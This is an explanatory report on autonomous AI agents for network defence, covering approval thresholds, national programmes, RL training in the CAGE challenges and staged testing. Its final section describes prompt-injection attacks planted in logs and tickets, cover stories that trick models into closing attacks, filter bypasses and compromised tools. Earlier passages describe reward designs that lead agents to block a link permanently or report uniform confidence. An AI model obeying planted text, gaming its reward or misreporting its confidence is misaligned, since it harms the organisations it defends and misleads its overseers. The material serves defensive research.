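Chismon's examples come from work that organisations already accept. Security testers may attack an application before it goes live, then report the flaws for the developers to fix. A SOC exports data from live systems to a separate platform and looks for attacks there. In both cases the search can't interrupt the service, and people decide what to change. The organisations have also done a lot of work beforehand, including settling legal questions and policies, to show that the activity won't harm the business.

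Rating actions this way avoids much of the problem with probabilities. If an organisation knows that a mistaken action does at most 1 unit of harm, an overconfident agent can't do much damage by taking it, as long as the organisation limits how often it can. If a mistake could do 5,000 units of harm, whether the agent can safely act alone depends on whether it is really right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Before any attack, the organisation can also study how much harm an action could do.

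Some of the NCSC's November advice on agentic attacks suits this approach. It recommends limiting how many requests each account can make, which honest users would seldom notice but which would slow an attacking agent considerably. It also recommends planting tripwires, such as a fake password, where no legitimate user would go. An alert from a tripwire is much more likely to be genuine than an ordinary alert. Ireland's cyber security agency expects current attack frameworks to trigger such traps because they favour speed over stealth.

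The difficulty is knowing that an action is low-risk. Chismon wants research on how to prove this deterministically, which means with a definite answer instead of a likely one. In one of his examples, AI analyses traffic logs and shows conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. An agent could then block any other route without cutting off a client.

Logs can't easily provide that much certainty. Suppose head office wants to let the agent block a foreign hosting company, and finds that no legitimate user has connected from there in 90 days. If such connections occurred at random about once a month, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 90 days. An auditor who connects once a year would probably be missing from the log. Head office would need other evidence, such as a contract or a server setting that lists every permitted route.

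Chismon's other example is to have AI take a program apart and show exactly which network calls it could ever make. This is more promising because it looks at what the program can do instead of what it has done so far. Computer scientists proved long ago that no method can give an exact answer for every program, but an analysis can still list every call the program could make, perhaps along with some it never makes. That is enough for a defender, because if the connection the agent wants to block isn't on the list, blocking it can't interrupt the program.

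Such a proof would no longer be valid once somebody updated the program, added a plug-in or changed a setting that the analysis relied on. It would also cover only that program, and the depot might depend on the same connection through another one. Still, relying on the proof would be safer than closing a port to see what stops working.

In October 2026, the NCSC added an AI chapter to its research problem book, a collection of questions for researchers. Until somebody answers Chismon's question, an organisation that calls an action low-risk is relying on its knowledge of its network, which may be out of date.

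### Cyber Shield

Britain plans to let agents do more than give advice. Cyber Shield, which the NCSC set out in July 2026, is meant to defend government networks and critical infrastructure across the country. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

The plan has six parts. It requires AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on working systems, and agents in different organisations that can communicate securely. Other agents would find and fix flaws, or use shared information to detect and contain intruders. The last two parts are automated scanning of important British networks and automated blocking of known malicious websites and networks.

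These tasks differ greatly in risk. Scanning already exists in some form and rarely disrupts anything. Fully autonomous repair does not yet exist, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, and the NCSC accepts that some functions need significant research progress. The order of work reflects these differences, as AI would first identify flaws and threats and only later move on to automated repair, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

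The organisation that owns a system would control the agent working on it and authorise real-time changes. This is sensible because a hospital knows better than a national agency which of its servers it can do without. The national plan therefore doesn't settle which actions need approval, and each owner has to decide separately.

National blocking is harder to leave to each owner, since its value comes from acting everywhere at once. It also needs stronger evidence than a local block, as the first rule shows. Suppose 10,000 organisations block a website, and a mistaken block would do 1 unit of harm to each, so D is 10,000. If the site is malicious but would have harmed only 50 of them, by 100 units each, L is 5,000. The threshold rises from 1% to 67%. The NCSC proposes to block sites that it already knows to be malicious, which should meet that threshold if its list is accurate and up to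 date.

NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as building "agentic detection, analysis and response". In July the NCSC gave no timetable for it. According to techUK, by November it had become a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the core platform and data and industry builds the defensive tools. The programme is still at an early stage, so it offers a plan for delegating authority but no results.

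### US Army Cyber Command

US Army Cyber Command uses agents in its operations, but it says that people still make all decisions about risk. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said at a conference in 2026, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). People are "in and on the loop" every day as the command defends its own networks and attacks others.

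Task Force Lexington, a unit of about ten people, develops and trains the agents. Each agent has a work role, such as analysing a computer for signs of intrusion, and a record of its qualifications. Eubank says the training meets the same standards as training for people in those roles. The trained agent then works on a mission while a person watches, and the unit retrains it if it makes a mistake.

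Giving each agent a narrow role makes its permissions easier to limit, since an agent that examines computers doesn't need to revoke certificates. But a qualification test that works for people may be less informative about an agent, because a person who passes it on familiar networks can usually recognise an unfamiliar one and ask for help, while an agent may carry on with the same confidence.

Eubank and his colleagues meet every day to set the agents' limits and decide whether a person or an agent should be accountable for each risk. So far they have always chosen a person. Eubank doesn't say how often people must approve an action beforehand and how often they only watch. The difference matters a great deal because, as he says, the agents move much faster than people.

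### Changing an agent's authority with the threat

Cyber Shield divides authority by owner, and Army Cyber Command reserves decisions about risk for people. Another option is to let autonomy vary with the threat, which the US Army considered in a 2026 wargame. An agent might need approval for most actions in peacetime but for few during an attack.

The two rules partly support this. When the enemy is known to be active, the same evidence makes a real attack more likely, so p rises. The loss per minute may also rise. If it rose from 10 units to 40 in the earlier example, waiting 15 minutes for a decision on the issuing certificate would lose 540 units. Asking saves only 400, so the agent should act without asking.

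But mistakes can also do more harm. An agent that wrongly shuts down a radio causes an inconvenience in peacetime, but in combat it may leave a crew without warning of an attack. If D rose fourfold along with the loss per minute, asking would avoid 1,600 units of loss and add 540, so the agent should still ask. At a higher threat level, the agent should therefore have more freedom to take some actions, such as blocking sessions, while others stay under the same control as before.

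If a wave of crude attacks is enough to loosen the agent's limits, an enemy could also launch one and then provoke the false alarm it wants. A commander should therefore set the agent's level of authority, relying partly on information from outside the network under attack. The extra authority should end after a fixed time unless the commander renews it. For a vehicle that may lose its link, the commander has to set that time before departure and make it long enough to cover the mission, because they can't renew the authority while the link is jammed.

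## Training and testing an agent before relying on it

A commander who decides before departure what an agent may do alone needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes. An untrained RL agent has to try harmful actions before it learns to avoid them, so researchers do most of the training, and much of the testing, in simulators rather than on working networks. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reported that they knew of no organisation that used an RL-trained agent to respond to attacks on a working network.

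### Learning by repeated play

An RL defender learns by playing the same kind of game many times. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action from a fixed list and gets a numerical reward. Each game, called an episode, ends after a set number of steps, and the simulator then starts another.

The agent sees alerts and the state of some computers, but not where the attacker is or what the attacker plans. It can have many actions to choose from, because it has to decide both what to do and where to do it. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained agents to defend a simulated network of 13 computers, where the agents chose from 145 actions at every step.

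The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Most of the researchers in this section train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). After each batch of play, PPO slightly raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for the others, and it limits how much the policy can change at once.

Training aims to maximise the expected discounted return:

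J = E[r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … + γᵀ × r_T]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is the average over many games. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Martinez and colleagues used 0.99, so a loss 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as the same loss now. With 0.97, it would count for only about 5% as much, and the agent would have little to gain from preventing slow damage.

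### A reward that teaches the agent to cut the link

Suppose an agent guards the link that head office uses to send the depot 20 messages an hour. Every hour, the agent either leaves the link open or blocks it. Each hour the link is open, a thief has a 2% chance of breaking in and doing 10 points of damage. The designer subtracts that damage from the agent's score but subtracts nothing for undelivered messages.

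Leaving the link open then loses an average of 0.2 points an hour. In a very long game with γ at 0.99, the discounted total is −20. Blocking the link loses nothing, so the agent learns to block it permanently and gets a perfect score even though the depot receives no messages.

The designer can correct this by subtracting m points for each undelivered message. Blocking the link now loses 20 × m points an hour, so leaving it open is better in normal times if m is more than 0.01. But if m is too high, the agent will leave the link open when it should block it. When the agent has detected a thief who is certain to do 10 points of damage in the next hour, blocking is better only if m is less than 0.5. Any value of m between 0.01 and 0.5 therefore produces the intended behaviour in this example. But messages on a real link vary widely in importance, so one penalty is unlikely to suit both a routine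 stock report and an urgent order for medicine.

Dudman and Bull (2025) report a similar problem in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*. They trained some agents with a simplified reward based on intruders and unreliable services. It left out whether users could reach those services and had no extra penalty for restoring a computer. Ordinary PPO agents trained this way restored computers and blocked traffic more often than agents trained on the full reward. Scored by the full reward, they averaged −6,300, little better than the −6,650 of agents that did nothing. Another design trained on the same simplified reward did much better, possibly in part because it could not block traffic.

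### The CAGE challenges

The best-known public tests of such agents are the CAGE challenges. The Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP), a defence partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, has run four since 2021. All four use the simulator CybORG. Agents can only lose points, so the best possible score is 0.

In the first two challenges, a single agent defended a small office network, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group counted four entries for the first and 20 for the second.

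The organisers tested entries to the first challenge against three attackers. One headed straight for the most important server, one explored the network more widely, and one did nothing. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the winner, which averaged −8.09 over 1,000 games of 100 steps against the direct attacker, −4.58 against the explorer, and a perfect 0 against the attacker that did nothing. Each step with the important server under the attacker's control loses the defender 10 points, so the winner's developers concluded that on average the server was never compromised. But with an average of −8.09, the attacker could still have held the server for several hundred steps across the 1,000 games.

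### Eighteen drones that relay messages

The third challenge, released in September 2022, tests communication most directly. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes it from a competing team's point of view. Eighteen drones form a network for people on the ground, and all left the factory with hidden malware that nobody can fully remove. At each step, the malware has a 5% chance of activating on a random drone. It can then infect neighbouring drones, flood the network, block addresses or silently intercept messages.

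The defending agent on each drone can try to remove an intruder from that drone if the intruder has only limited control, and this works 90% of the time. It can also try to retake another drone, which works 75% of the time, though other drones mistake this for an attack 15% of the time. Its other options are to block a drone, unblock one or wait.

Each drone sends one message per step for up to 500 steps, so the team sends 9,000 messages in a full game. The team loses a point for every message that the malware blocks or intercepts, that exceeds the available bandwidth or that has no route to its destination. If the malware takes over every drone, the team also loses all the points for the remaining steps. Readers can treat the points lost, divided by 9,000, as the share of messages that failed.

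| Defence | Average score | Messages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292 | 92% |
| PPO | −7,618 | 85% |
| PPO, with agents exchanging short messages | −6,745 | 75% |
| Hand-written rules | −1,578 | 18% |
| Seven hand-written agents and eleven trained ones | −1,488 | 17% |
| No malware at all | −355 | 4% |

The hand-written rules come from Hicks and colleagues' own agent. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity at each step. When a drone stops broadcasting, its neighbours treat it as taken over by malware, warn the others, block it, retake control of it and then unblock it. In July 2023 this agent led the provisional ranking, and hand-written agents from several teams were well ahead of every trained one.

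Ordinary PPO couldn't learn this method because its observation described only the present. To notice that a neighbour has stopped broadcasting, an agent has to remember that the neighbour was broadcasting a moment ago. When Hicks and colleagues added the missing information, the average score improved to −6,884. They suspected that random penalties for unreachable drones made the reward too noisy to learn from, but removing those penalties during training didn't raise the average, which was −6,771 with them.

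A curriculum helped much more. The researchers put one trained agent in a team of 17 hand-written ones, then gradually replaced more of the hand-written agents with trained ones. The best mixture beat the hand-written agents alone by about 90 points, but one message in six still failed. Nobody has worked out the best achievable score, so we don't know how much better a defence could do.

### Five agents on separate networks

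TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes the fourth challenge, which ran from February to May 2024. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, say it was meant to test whether several learning agents could defend an office network. The network supports a military base that coordinates drones. Four agents each defend one zone of two deployed networks, and a fifth defends headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, which has no defender, and always keeps a foothold there.

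For every game, the simulator randomly gives each zone one to six servers and three to ten users' computers. Simulated users work on these computers and connect to services. They sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email, and about 1% of their harmless actions raise a false alert.

Blocking traffic takes one step, removing malicious software takes three, and restoring a computer takes five, during which its user can't work. Most failures carry a penalty of 1 to 5 points, but the penalty is 10 when local work fails in an operational zone during that zone's mission. An unnecessary restore at that point could therefore lose as many as 50 points. Whether blocking traffic is right depends on the phase, because the rules call for an operational zone to disconnect from the other networks during its own mission.

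The score is the average over 100 games of 500 steps against one scripted attacker. The best entry that didn't depend on hand-written rules finished fifth, according to its developers' paper, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). The entry represented the network as a graph of computers and connections, which let it cope with the changing layouts.

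Rice and colleagues later examined the two trained defenders that researchers most often use for comparison. In repeated tests, KEEP averaged −191 and H-MARL Expert −131, close to their published scores. Much of that loss comes from a one-point penalty for every order to restore a computer, which the challenge's penalty tables don't list. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's loss and about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders in a direct comparison. H-MARL Expert therefore leads mostly because it sends fewer restore orders.

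Luck also affects the scores. The official test fixes the random events in the network but not the agent's own random choices, so two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 games. The top two entries in the competition were only 4.65 points apart. Training adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a partly corrected procedure, the three versions' average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

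They also found that the simulator discards an order, without an error message, if the agent is still busy with an earlier one. They added a supervisory program that could order restores, made the attacker more destructive, and checked whether the orders were carried out. KEEP carried out 60.5% and H-MARL 35.8%. A tester who counted orders instead of completed actions would have greatly overestimated the supervisor's effect.

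### Recent agents and training environments

An ordinary RL agent is built for a computer network of one size, because its neural network has separate inputs and outputs for each computer. Dudman and Bull's agent, from November 2025, can work on networks of different sizes. It converts the observation into a graph, then summarises the graph in 70 numbers, however large the graph is. It then chooses one of five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a fixed rule uses the alerts to pick which computer to act on.

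After about 2,000 training games in CAGE 4, using a copy of this agent in each segment gave an average score of −2,048, compared with −2,825 for ordinary PPO. The copies acted 6 to 7% of the time, while the PPO agents acted about a third of the time. Training a separate agent for each segment gave −2,773, too close to PPO to count as an improvement. The −2,048 score is still about ten times KEEP's loss. Dudman and Bull say that the best competition entries were specialised for the challenge, while their own aim was a design that other developers could add to existing agents.

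In October 2026, Martinez and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to help train a defensive agent. When an attack spread to another computer, the training system recorded the situation. From time to time it asked the model what the agent should have done, and gave the agent a bonus of up to 0.01 points for choosing the recommended action or a similar one. After training, the researchers removed the model because it was too slow and they didn't want a live defence to depend on it.

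The tutor mainly sped up learning. Against the direct attacker in CAGE 2, the tutored agent averaged −61 after 100,000 steps, while PPO alone averaged −90. After 300,000 steps the averages were closer, at −17.9 with the tutor and −21.5 without it. In CAGE 1 the tutored agent finished at −22.3 against the same attacker, well short of the competition winner's −8.09, although the two teams may have used different versions of the simulator.

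Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went further in July and had a small agent copy a language model's decisions. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on cybersecurity text. At each step the researchers calculated a training loss:

L = −log π(a | s)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small agent would choose the teacher's action, a, in situation s. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. After 240 games, an agent with 64,910 parameters performed about as well as the teacher in a modified version of CAGE 2. PPO alone never consistently outperformed it, even over 50,000 games.

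When the agent then learned from the simulator's reward, its score fell, and seven attempts to prevent this failed. Tholl and colleagues suggest that the policy that earns the most reward may differ from the teacher's. But they measured performance by that same reward, so the fall may instead come from a weakness in the training method.

*Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), presented in October, describes a training environment built as an emulated network that runs real routing, web and file-sharing software. Simulated users browse websites and open files while an attacker steals data. So far the researchers have used it to test a program that classifies traffic, not an agent that responds to attacks.

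The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.88 on traffic like its training data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of cases found. The score was 0.82 with more realistic timing, but fell to 0.27 in a version where browsers repeatedly tried and failed to look up an address for sending usage data. These harmless lookups made up about 90% of the connections.

These projects all report some form of generalisation or transfer, but they changed different things between training and testing.

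| Project | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dudman and Bull | Simulator, attacker and kinds of alert | Number of computers in each segment |
| Martinez and colleagues | Network and attacker | Random events in each game |
| Tholl and colleagues | Network and attacker in each test | Random events in each game |
| Hürten and colleagues | Network and type of attack | Timing, length and mix of traffic |

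Martinez and colleagues even adapted the tutor's instructions to each attacker. Tholl and colleagues tried the method on nine more networks, with 4 to 12 computers, but for each one they repeated the distillation and adapted the attacker. They showed that the method works on several networks, but they didn't show that an agent trained on one network can defend another.

### Why a good score may not carry over

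In a simulator, an action has only the effects that somebody programmed. Restoring a computer in CAGE 4 always takes five steps, but a real restore can fail halfway, bring back an old flaw or delete an unsent order. Decoys may also work better in a simulator than on a real network. Claypoole (2025) found in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* that decoys in CAGE 2 blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have directly given the attacker full control of a computer. A skilled attacker might recognise a decoy, and the attacker in CAGE 4 has an action for doing so.

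Agents also learn the habits of the attackers they train against. Rice and colleagues made the CAGE 4 attacker take control faster, return to computers it already held and spend more time doing damage, without giving it any new abilities. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. Both defenders lost about six times as much after these changes to a familiar attacker, so neither has been shown to handle an unfamiliar one.

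One way to test a finished defender is to train a new attacker against it. The consultancy Frazer-Nash (2024) measures "exploitability", how much an attacker gains by switching to the tactics the defender handles worst. It reports that exploitability in CAGE 2 fell from 39.5 to −12.5, meaning its search no longer found a better attack. This is stronger evidence than a score against a fixed script, but another search could still find a better attack.

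Graph-based agents partly solve the problem of changing layouts, since they can at least run on a network of a new size. But real networks also gain new kinds of device and new dependencies between services. An agent that handles ten computers as easily as five may still fail to account for the depot's need for a server that its training network didn't have.

People may be the hardest thing to simulate. Simulated users choose their actions at random from a short list, while real employees all log in at nine, replace laptops and install programs that flood the network with failed lookups. Attacks are also far too common in the simulator. Every game of CAGE 4 contains one, so an agent can do well by treating most suspicious events as attacks. The same approach would cause constant false alarms on a working network, where nearly all suspicious events are harmless. The first challenge helped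 check for this problem by including an attacker that did nothing, and testers should include long periods without any attack.

### Choosing between RL and a language model

RL agents are clearly faster and cheaper to run than LLM agents. The agent that Tholl and colleagues trained has about 120,000 times fewer parameters than its teacher, so it needs far less computing power for each decision. The main expense of RL comes earlier, from building a simulator and training the agent. The training itself can take little computing time. Hicks and colleagues trained each policy in about three and a half hours on one desktop computer. An LLM agent needs little or no training, but its owner pays for every investigation.

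Language models can explain their decisions, though not always accurately, while an RL policy normally outputs only an action. Dudman and Bull's short list of readable actions lets the analyst see which action the agent has selected, but doesn't explain why it selected that action.

A language model's general knowledge also helps it on an unfamiliar network. The LLM teacher in Tholl and colleagues' study beat PPO without any training in the simulator, although people had refined its instructions there. A small agent trained to copy the teacher's decisions keeps the speed of RL, but it also copies the teacher's mistakes and doesn't provide its explanations. An LLM agent is the better starting point for an office where analysts can check its reasons. A small trained agent is better for a vehicle whose communications are jammed, if the agent's tasks are narrow enough to test thoroughly.

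### From recorded logs to live authority

An organisation should test any kind of agent in stages and record the same four measures at each stage. Missed attacks are the share of real attacks that the agent fails to act on. False containments are the share of harmless events that lead it to block or isolate something. Messages lost are legitimate messages that don't arrive in time, compared with the number lost without the agent. Recovery time runs from the agent's action until normal service returns, including any time people spend undoing the action.

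Replaying recorded logs is the testing stage that takes the fewest resources. Testers give the agent past events whose causes analysts have established and record what it would have done. They can count missed attacks and false containments, but they can't measure lost messages or recovery time, because the agent's actions don't change the recorded events.

Emulation fills that gap by testing the agent on a copy of the network built with real software. The agent blocks traffic and restores computers while test orders pass continuously between head office and the depot. The testers should keep some attackers, network layouts and patterns of user activity out of development and use them only in the final test. They should also compare the agent's commands with what the network did, since a real firewall can fail to carry out a command, just as CybORG does.

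The agent can then move to the working network in an advice-only role, where it recommends actions and analysts decide whether to take them. For their own agent, Dudman and Bull recommend trying this role on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, partly to see how people respond to its advice. For each recommendation, the testers record whether the alarm was real and which messages would have been stopped by blocking the connection. This is the first stage that exposes the agent to real users. It reveals less about missed attacks because real attacks are rare, so testers should add staged ones. They also need to check independently whether an attack occurred, because an analyst who simply agrees with the agent won't catch its errors.

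In the last stage, the agent gets limited authority on the live system. It might be allowed to block single sessions for ten minutes on a few computers, with a cap on blocks per hour. The organisation compares lost messages and recovery times with the emulation results and withdraws the authority if the live results are much worse. Good results support giving the agent more scope for that action only, because even a thousand correct session blocks are little evidence about whether it should revoke a certificate.

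### How many error-free trials are enough

If an agent makes an error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, testers need enough error-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 0.1%, p is 0.001 and n is 2,995, or about 3,000 trials. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a close estimate of n. Bounding the rate below 1% takes about 300 error-free trials, and below 0.01% about 30,000. If the agent makes one error, the testers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the claim that its error rate is below 0.1%.

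Most published tests are too small to rule out rare failures. An agent that avoided a disaster in all 100 games of a CAGE 4 evaluation could still suffer one in up to 3% of games. Martinez and colleagues tested each agent over 20 games, and an error-free run of that length would rule out only error rates above about 14%.

Missed attacks and false containments need separate trials. If a staged attack takes an hour, 3,000 of them would take 125 days on one emulated network, or about six days on 20 copies. Harmless cases are easier to collect, since the earlier example has about 1,000 false alerts a day. But the formula assumes the trials are independent and resemble what the agent will meet later. If the same backup program raises an alert every night, 3,000 of those alerts amount to little more than one trial. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who looks for cases the agent gets wrong.

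Even a proven rate of 0.1% may be too high, because with 1,000 harmless alerts a day it allows one false containment a day. That is tolerable if the agent blocks one user for ten minutes, but not if it revokes the certificate that every order to the depot depends on. The result also applies only to the version the organisation tested. KEEP's retrained versions differed widely, so the count should start from zero whenever somebody retrains the agent or replaces its language model.

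## Preventing attackers and insiders from misusing the agent

Error-free trials are weak evidence that the agent will withstand an opponent who studies it to find the cases it gets wrong. Such an opponent has plenty to gain, because whoever controls the agent at head office can read the office's mail and logs, lock accounts and revoke certificates. Misuse of these powers is hard to spot because the agent's job includes drastic action at odd hours. Somebody would investigate if a bookkeeper's account revoked ten certificates at three in the morning, but if the agent did it, the SOC might assume it was stopping an attack.

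An attacker can feed false data to the agent's sensors, plant instructions in text it reads, or tamper with its model, updates or tools. Authorised people can also abuse it using the access they already have.

### Deceiving the sensors

An agent can monitor a network only through the network's records. An intruder can choose a path that leaves few records, disguise malicious activity as normal, or hide it among harmless events. An attacker can also trick the agent into acting against a friendly party. For example, if an attacker makes hundreds of failed logins in a depot's name, the agent may block the depot.

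Small, calculated changes to what an RL agent observes can make its neural network choose a harmful action, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Changes designed to mislead agents trained with one learning algorithm often mislead agents trained with another, so keeping the agent's design secret gives limited protection.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to falsify anything. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), every simulated defender did significantly worse against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning than against scripted ones, possibly because the trained attacker tended to exploit software flaws, which was faster and took fewer observable steps. A defender trained with noisy alerts still did best, so training with unreliable sensors may help.

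Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used real files to test a neural network that judges programs from their raw bytes. Adding random or harmless data to malicious programs got at most 1% of them past the detector, but adding data calculated from the detector's internals got up to 16.8% through. Organisations therefore have good reason to guard their detection models as carefully as their keys.

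The same detector wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with other tools. An agent that quarantined everything the detector flagged could disable a supplier's legitimate program because the supplier had changed its tools. A second detector, which examined how each file was organised, still caught 99.2% of the malware in this test. Using two detectors that rely on different features makes it less likely that malware will be missed or harmless programs flagged.

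Harmless activity can also hide an attack. Canale simulated the network of a large technology company, with a detection system that gives less weight to events that happen often. When staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the system went from catching 70% of attacks by new malicious programs to catching 5%. The staff weren't trying to hide attacks, but an intruder who could trigger many installations might get the same effect.

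The best general countermeasure is to compare records from several systems, because the attacker then has to falsify all of them consistently. With a limit of ten false positives a day, linking evidence about related people, devices and services raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%. Detection of attacks confined to one system rose only from 63% to 66%. Linking also depends on reference lists such as the inventory of laptops. Without that inventory, false positives rose by 64%, so an attacker who can edit it can weaken the defence.

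An organisation can list trusted connections that the agent may never cut on its own, such as the one to the depot. This stops attackers from using failed logins to trick the agent into cutting off the depot, but it also prevents the agent from cutting off a thief working from inside it. The agent should therefore alert an analyst whenever the list prevents it from acting.

### Instructions planted in logs, emails and tickets

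A language model receives its owner's instructions and the data it examines as a single stream of text. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model has no principled way to tell a command from text it should only examine. They call prompt injection the leading unsolved problem in the security of advanced models.

An attacker can get text to the agent without breaking in. For example, when a server logs a failed login, it records the username the attacker typed, and an agent that later reads the log reads that text. Outsiders can write even more in emails and support tickets.

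Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, using artificial logs and GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. For each test, they planted text in 120 malicious log entries and counted how often it led the model to play down or ignore the attack. The table shows how often the planted text worked without defences and with their strictest defence, which marked log fields as untrusted and limited the model to fixed answers.

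| Planted text | Labelling entries | Summarising them | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| A false claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| An imitation of trusted formatting | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |

Crude orders almost never worked, but false claims of authority and false formatting often did. Summaries were the most vulnerable. The model usually left the attack out or softened its description, and seldom described it as harmless. An analyst who reads only the summary can't notice such omissions or softening. Adding defences didn't always help. Marking fields as untrusted cut the success of false authority claims in labelling to 15%, but also limiting the answers raised it to 33%.

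Longer documents are also risky. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), planted text succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65%) against models that process industrial paperwork. Attempts to make the model falsify information worked best, succeeding 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task. An agent that checks head office's mail will read the same kind of attachments, although the models tested weren't defence agents.

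Newer models resist planted orders better. In Canale's simulation, fixed instructions of this kind made Google's Gemini 4 close no attacks. Canale then let another model write the planted text, see the verdict and try again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that a suspicious program was part of approved maintenance. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. Within eight attempts, the attacker got it to close 56% of the rest, or about 34 of the 46 in total. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without planted text and 17% of the rest after one attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise that share. A real intruder doesn't normally see the verdict, but can often guess it from whether anyone cuts the connection.

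Filters catch many crude attempts. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put an off-the-shelf filter between the logs and the model. The filter raised the share of hostile entries recognised from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. The median check time rose from 0.3 seconds to about 14. At that speed, one machine could check the 1,010 daily alerts from the earlier illustration in about four hours but could not check every login as it happened.

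The 94.5% figure is probably too optimistic against a determined attacker. The hostile entries came from public collections of harmful requests, and nobody adapted them to the filter. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who tuned their attacks to 12 published defences and bypassed them with success rates above 90%. A cover story also contains no order for a filter to find. Because the main model never sees a blocked entry, an attacker could add an obvious injection to an entry containing real evidence to keep the agent from examining it, so the SOC should send every blocked entry to an analyst.

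Rules outside the model give stronger protection. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close only the others. The system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. The adaptive attacker targeted seven of the remaining attacks and hid none, because each had also caused an alert that the attacker couldn't influence. With only seven cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%. On three new simulated networks, the model hid four attacks from analysts even without planted text. The rules also help only with attacks that the system detects, and it detected just 14 of 81 attacks of types that its developer had not used to tune the detection rules.

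### A compromised model, update or tool

An attacker who can't fool the agent may be able to tamper with it or its tools. Its supplier can ship a malicious update, somebody can corrupt its training data, or an intruder can take over a tool it uses. Many language model agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, an attacker who controls a server that uses this protocol can manipulate the data the agent receives and direct its actions. In the certificate example, a compromised ticket search could return a fake ticket for a replacement laptop, which might lead the agent to close the case.

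Attackers can exploit an agent's broad permissions by compromising a minor tool it uses. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five partner agencies describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker compromises one of the agent's low-risk tools and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs record these as actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

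A harmful update can look like an improvement to a SOC that tracks only false alarms. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts, then trained it further with RL in six separate runs. After RL, the model closed 94–99% of false alarms, up from 89%. But it also wrongly closed 43–86% of alerts for attack types missing from its training, up from 36%.

The reward may explain this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was false and lost 1 if it was an attack. Sending it to a person earned nothing if it was false and 0.5 if it was an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns an average of 1 − 2p and asking a person earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays whenever

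1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

An agent that followed this rule would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Nobody had tampered with the model, but anyone able to change the reward could cause the same fault deliberately.

Training Canale's small models also made one of the safeguards ineffective. The system let a model close an alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence, and the trained models reported 90% for every answer. A limit on an agent should depend on something the agent doesn't report about itself, such as the type of alert or the value of the account.

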